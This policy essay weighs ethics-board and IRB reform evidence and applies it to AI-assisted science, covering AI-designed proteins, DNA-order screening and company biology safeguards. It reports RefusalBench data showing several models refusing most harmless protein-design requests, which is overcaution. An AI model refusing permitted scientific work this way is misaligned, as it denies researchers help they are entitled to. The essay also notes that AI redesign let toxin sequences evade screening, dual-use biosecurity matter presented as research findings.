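The hospitals had reasons to review studies that another board had already approved. Under the Common Rule, an institution remains responsible for the people in those studies. It also needs to know whether its pharmacy and nurses can handle the work, and its radiation and biosafety committees often use the same computer system as the ethics board. Green and colleagues accept that some local review is necessary, but their participants felt strongly that many institutions did far more than was needed.

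The reform also moved work onto the researchers. The lead scientist's team now has to relay messages between the central board and every hospital, and may have to explain one board's forms to staff at 20 hospitals. The change may slow low-risk studies, because most institutions approve expedited studies in under two weeks and coordinating a single review can take more effort than obtaining several quick ones. People who run the system described this at the workshop, which produced no measurements, so it can't show how often this happens.

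Researchers still disagree about the overall effect of the single-board rule. Min-Fu Tsan, a research scientist in Richmond, Virginia, argues that it has removed the delays that multiple boards caused. Joshua Pearce, an engineer who wants patients to have more say over research, rejects this in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026). He quotes a study's conclusion that "many of the anticipated benefits of the policy have yet to be realized". He also cites a large study in which central approval took a median of 216 days from the opening call. Without a comparison, that figure shows that a single board can be slow, but not that several would have been faster.

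European data help to separate the two effects. In the study of brain-injury patients, *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports that hospitals waited a median of 98 days where one central approval covered the whole country, and 189 days where other hospitals' boards then did another extensive review. Purely local approval was faster than either, so centralising does not guarantee speed even when it works as intended. These comparisons are between countries, which also differ in many other ways. Europe's single application for drug trials has also disappointed sponsors, partly because separate ethics reviews continue.

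Boards can also review studies faster without handing work to anyone else. Pearce cites the Real-Time IRB project, which cut review time from 63 days to 18.8.

### Exempting low-risk studies

The revised Common Rule of 2019 exempted more research from ethics review. It also ended yearly re-review for most studies that had received expedited review, and for studies that had finished treating participants and were only analysing data or following patients in ordinary care.

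Tsan measured the effect at the 107 to 109 Veterans Affairs facilities that did research on people between 2016 and 2024. The medical journalist Stacey Kusterbeck reports that Tsan found the number of exempt studies rose by 259 percent and the number of protocols that needed continuing review fell by 44 percent.

So the boards' caseload fell, although Tsan counted protocols rather than hours. The gain for each researcher is probably modest, because moving a study from expedited review to exemption usually saves less than two weeks of waiting. Ending yearly renewals saves a little work for as long as the study lasts.

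Tsan also tracked five measures of how well the facilities protected participants. Serious unexpected harm from research and the amount of research done without a board's approval did not change. The other three measures got worse, as more researchers continued after their approval had lapsed, more failed to get permission to use medical records, and more failed to get informed consent.

Tsan concludes that the revised rule seems to have weakened protection. The evidence is thin, because there was no control group and the pandemic disrupted hospitals midway through the period. Exempting simple studies also leaves boards with the harder ones, in which researchers may always have made more mistakes. The rate for the remaining studies could therefore worsen even if nobody became more careless. The unchanged harm figure is more reassuring, but serious harm is so rare that a small increase would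 be hard to detect.

Exemptions also depend on knowing which work is safe. NIH could rely on tests of weakened bacteria when it loosened the recombinant DNA guidelines, but a review board usually has only a researcher's description of a study.

### Old habits

A researcher may gain nothing from an exemption if the university does not apply it. IFP describes a rare-disease study that used only samples already in storage, which would normally qualify for exempt or expedited review. Approval took two and a half years. The university discouraged the scientists from writing their own application and sent them to an employee who wrote such documents, and the first draft took six months. Animal research has the same problem, as COGR's survey of unnecessary protocol renewals showed.

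IFP traces this caution to the federal suspensions of research around 2000, when inspectors often focused on small lapses in procedure. Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff, whose job was to avoid penalties. A university that drops an unnecessary step saves its scientists some time but takes the blame if something then goes wrong. A reform that leaves the penalties unchanged therefore gives universities little reason to drop such steps.

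IFP proposes letting federally funded scientists choose any qualified board and forbidding their universities from repeating the review. Companies already have that choice, and the share of research on experimental drugs reviewed by independent boards rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021. But IFP's comparison may overstate how much faster independent boards are, because it uses figures from one such board and a single veterans' hospital between 2009 and 2011. Boards that depend on applicants' fees also have a reason to be lenient.

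## What does this evidence imply for AI used in science?

AI-for-science means using AI systems to propose, plan, run or analyse scientific research. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the results of a search of a huge DNA database by about 950 agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). The search found enzymes associated with an array of repeated DNA, a pattern reminiscent of the bacterial system behind gene editing (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*). Nobody yet knew what the enzymes did. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quoted a biologist who considered the discovery essentially the same as an unpublished finding that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, Anthropic's AI.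 Protein design gave more practical results. Claude designed 1,320 small proteins to latch onto 15 targets, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, and 354 worked, against 14 of the 15 targets (Anthropic, 2026, *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*).

AI also does a growing share of research on AI. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Scientists in other fields use Claude to generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data (Anthropic, *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions*, 2026). Anthropic and the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, are exploring how agents could do months of manual analysis in hours.

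### Rules that already apply

The older safety rules do not depend on who had the idea for an experiment. If Claude designs a protein, a university laboratory that puts the gene for it into bacteria must still follow the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA. Some of Claude's designs attached to the human, monkey and mouse versions of TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, which makes them easier to study in animals. An animal committee would still have to approve the study, and a later trial on people would have to go through an ethics board and the FDA. These rules mostly don't apply to work done only on a computer, though ethics review can apply if it uses private records that identify people. The 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens still allows funding for most purely computational work.

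Scientists who want to make a designed protein usually order its gene from a DNA synthesis company. Many of these companies compare orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, and the May 2025 order on gain-of-function research told officials to revise or replace it. AI has made screening harder. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

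Some developers also limit what a model learns. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for its DNA model Evo 2. The model is therefore poor at predicting how mutations affect those viruses, which makes it less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to anyone planning harm.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university's own protein model could qualify. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models would not, because their makers sell them for many other purposes. However, the Act puts most duties for such general models on their developers rather than on scientists who use them. The exemption does not affect the rules on laboratories, animals or trials.

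### Safeguards that AI companies set

Some of the tightest limits on AI in biology come from the companies that make the models. No government, funder or university sets these limits, so they aren't safety regulation in the strict sense, but scientists who depend on the models can't ignore them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, checks each request and passes it to a weaker model if it detects a restricted subject. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped midway through a task. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), all the safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. But that average is a poor guide to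 how often biologists are affected, since most users never ask the questions that the classifier blocks.

In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the reduction was mostly in everyday health questions, teaching and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

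Anthropic's reason is that useful and dangerous biology often involve the same work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from toxic components of snake venom. The company also argues that without a crude classifier it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months, making physicists and programmers wait too.

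Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes another route now available to vetted scientists, an access programme developed with the US government for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for professionals. In September the programme was open only to a set of US organisations.

Anthropic's protein tests give a rough idea of what a biologist loses by using a weaker model. When each model worked on all the targets at once, 26.7 percent of the designs by Mythos Preview, a more capable model, attached to their targets, against 22.6 percent for Opus 4.8, which was generally available. To get 100 working proteins, a laboratory would need to make about 375 designs from Mythos Preview or 442 from Opus. The loss is modest, and Opus succeeded on TNFα, where Mythos Preview failed. The gap may have widened since, because Mythos 5.1 reached nearly 50 percent, though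 on a different set of 12 targets. These figures also assume that the weaker model answers the question.

### How often models refuse harmless biology

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on 47 protein-design tasks to measure how often they refuse. Each task had three versions that differed only in the target. In one task, the model had to design a protein that attaches to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin on the select agent list. Each model received every version five times in May 2026. The benchmark also included 15 openly harmful requests, which any careful model should refuse.

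| Share of requests refused | Harmless human target | Select agent, toxin or similar target | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
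| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6 percent or less of the harmless requests. Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless targets from its rate on the most dangerous ones. Grok refused 81.7 percent of the most dangerous requests and 3.0 percent of the harmless ones, for a score of 0.787. Opus 4.7 refused 100 percent and 76.6 percent, for a score of 0.234, down from 0.667 for the previous version, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more of the 141 requests than Opus 4.6 did, and 21 of those 23 were harmless. Both versions refused every request in the most dangerous group, so this test showed no benefit from Anthropic's stricter settings.

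The score is a little unfair to cautious models. The requests about toxins and select agents described legitimate research, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them, and a scientist working on an antidote would prefer a model with a lower score. But none of the requests came with proof of who was asking, and a company may reasonably treat a stranger differently from a vetted laboratory.

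Refusals also do not necessarily mean lost research, because someone typing questions can rephrase them or switch to another model in minutes. A refusal is more disruptive when a model runs a chain of programs by itself, because a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of such a system in which three of six models refused every task. They work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and had encountered these refusals in their own work. They did not measure hours, money or papers lost, and their own test came before Fable 5.

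The access programme could make such a measurement possible, because biologists at the first American organisations to join got the stronger model before similar biologists elsewhere. Researchers could compare how much each group's output changed. But the organisations that joined first were probably the keenest users of AI, and their output may have been rising faster before they joined.

### When review takes half the time

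If AI makes research faster, a review that used to be a small part of a project becomes a large one. Suppose a project takes 12 months, of which 2 are spent waiting for approval, and AI cuts the other 10 months to 2. Review's share of the time goes from

2 ÷ (2 + 10) = one-sixth

to

2 ÷ (2 + 2) = one-half

If a project takes ten months of a scientist's work and two months of committee review, AI that makes the work five times as fast shortens the project from twelve months to four, so the whole project goes only three times as fast. Even if the work took no time, the project would still take two months, because the review takes as long as before. Halving the review to one month would let a scientist who runs one project at a time finish 9 percent more projects a year without AI, and a third more with it.

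Many projects will not speed up this much. Claude designed its proteins in sessions of 24 to 48 hours, work that can take a specialist weeks or months, but the laboratory tests still took weeks. In a three-year trial with a two-month review, the review takes 5.6 percent of the time. If AI saved six months of preparation and analysis, that share would rise only to 6.7 percent, and patients would still take just as long to recover or relapse. Checking also takes up some of the time saved. In a test Anthropic describes, agents could not reliably collect virus sequences from a public database until researchers gave them a fixed retrieval program, which raised accuracy to nearly 100 percent.

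Review would therefore be most burdensome for short studies that are mainly analysis, such as studies of patient records. Many are low-risk and may already qualify for an exemption, but the university has to apply it.

Scientists can work on something else while they wait, as Hunter pointed out about ethics review, and AI makes it easier to run several projects at once. But if scientists with AI send three times as many protocols to a committee with the same staff, a two-month wait will get longer. The FDA's reviews became faster when it hired more reviewers, and ethics boards and animal committees would probably need more staff too.

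### What carries over from older rules

Fixed costs fall hardest on small teams. After the 1962 drug law, smaller companies stopped launching new drugs, and small firms are less likely to pioneer a new type of medical device. A vetting programme could have the same effect, because a small laboratory can't spread the work of applying over hundreds of scientists as a large institution can.

American stem cell research seems to have suffered while scientists waited to learn what the government would fund. Scientists who use AI also face this kind of uncertainty. A biologist who built an automated system on Claude in early 2026 could not have known that the next version would refuse more than twice as many harmless requests.

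Scientists can also move their work to avoid restrictions, and much more easily than they could under the older rules. American stem cell scientists had to find foreign partners or private donors, whereas a biologist can change AI providers in an afternoon. Weidener and colleagues found no clear difference between American and Asian models, so scientists would be moving between companies more than between countries. But the models that refuse least tend to be poor at spotting danger. Mistral Large 3 refused just one of 75 attempts to get help with openly harmful requests. A strict safeguard on one model may therefore send harmless work, and perhaps some harmful work, to models with hardly any safeguards.

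### What is different about AI

Software is easy to copy. An accident in a chemistry laboratory burns the people in it, but a model published for download can be on thousands of computers within a day, and nobody can recall it. Easy copying also makes rules easier to correct when people can reach a model only through the developer's servers. Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards for every user about two months after launch, whereas the FDA took about ten years to move daily-wear contact lenses to a less strictly regulated class.

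The harms from AI could also be much larger. Most accidents in the history of these rules were local, like the fire at UCLA or the death of a volunteer at Johns Hopkins, but an engineered pathogen might spread around the world. Anthropic found in its own tests that Fable 5 could give someone making a biological weapon capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

This changes how much slowdown would be worth accepting. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year in lost research and a severe pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by

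$1 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 10,000

Nobody can measure a change that small, so the decision has to rest on judgement about how much AI helps an attacker. The studies of past rules don't measure that, though they can help estimate the $1 billion. Biologists couldn't measure the risk of recombinant DNA in 1974 either, and it turned out to be small.

### Should governments approve AI models as they approve drugs?

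Kahn reports that in September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Others have proposed requiring a licence modelled on premarket approval.

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argues that lawsuits and criminal law come too late and work poorly for harms that are hard to trace to a cause. He proposes a specialist agency that would classify algorithms by their potential for harm and keep the most dangerous off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective. *Safe Before Sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on the FDA's oversight of novel high-risk devices. It proposes requiring developers to prove safety at approval points before and during release, and giving the regulator direct access to the evidence.

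The stent study supports part of this case, because European doctors learned from trials that only American rules required. An AI licence could inform scientists in the same way if the regulator published the test results. Today a scientist who wants to compare how two models handle biology has to rely on the developers or on small independent tests like RefusalBench.

Daniel Carpenter, who found more safety problems in drugs approved near a deadline, argues with Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying the FDA would suit the most advanced models badly. A drug is a fixed molecule for a stated disease, while users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval. Regulators can't design a trial for harms that nobody has thought of, and responsibility is divided among the companies that build, host and adapt a model. Carpenter and Ezell think governments should first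 learn from lighter rules and better testing methods. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society more fragile. Fewer companies launched new drugs after 1962, which gives some support to the concern about concentration, although regulation was not the only cause.

Review time is another problem. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months. The FDA aims to review an ordinary drug in 10 months, and a review that long would end after the model had been replaced. A short deadline would avoid this, but it might also lead to hurried decisions, as Carpenter suspects happened with drugs.

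A licence for AI would regulate sales, as drug approval does, but it would affect research more directly because scientists use AI as a tool. If approval delayed a model by six months, every laboratory that planned to use it would wait, including those studying galaxies or earthquakes. A licence covering only advanced biology would avoid delaying them, and Anthropic's separate access programme shows that a developer can divide a model this way.

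Licensing also covers only the developers that a government can reach. Mulligan argues that people denied an approved drug turn to untested substitutes. By the same reasoning, some scientists would switch to unlicensed models from elsewhere. Screening DNA orders has an advantage here because the company that makes the DNA can check a sequence regardless of which model designed it.
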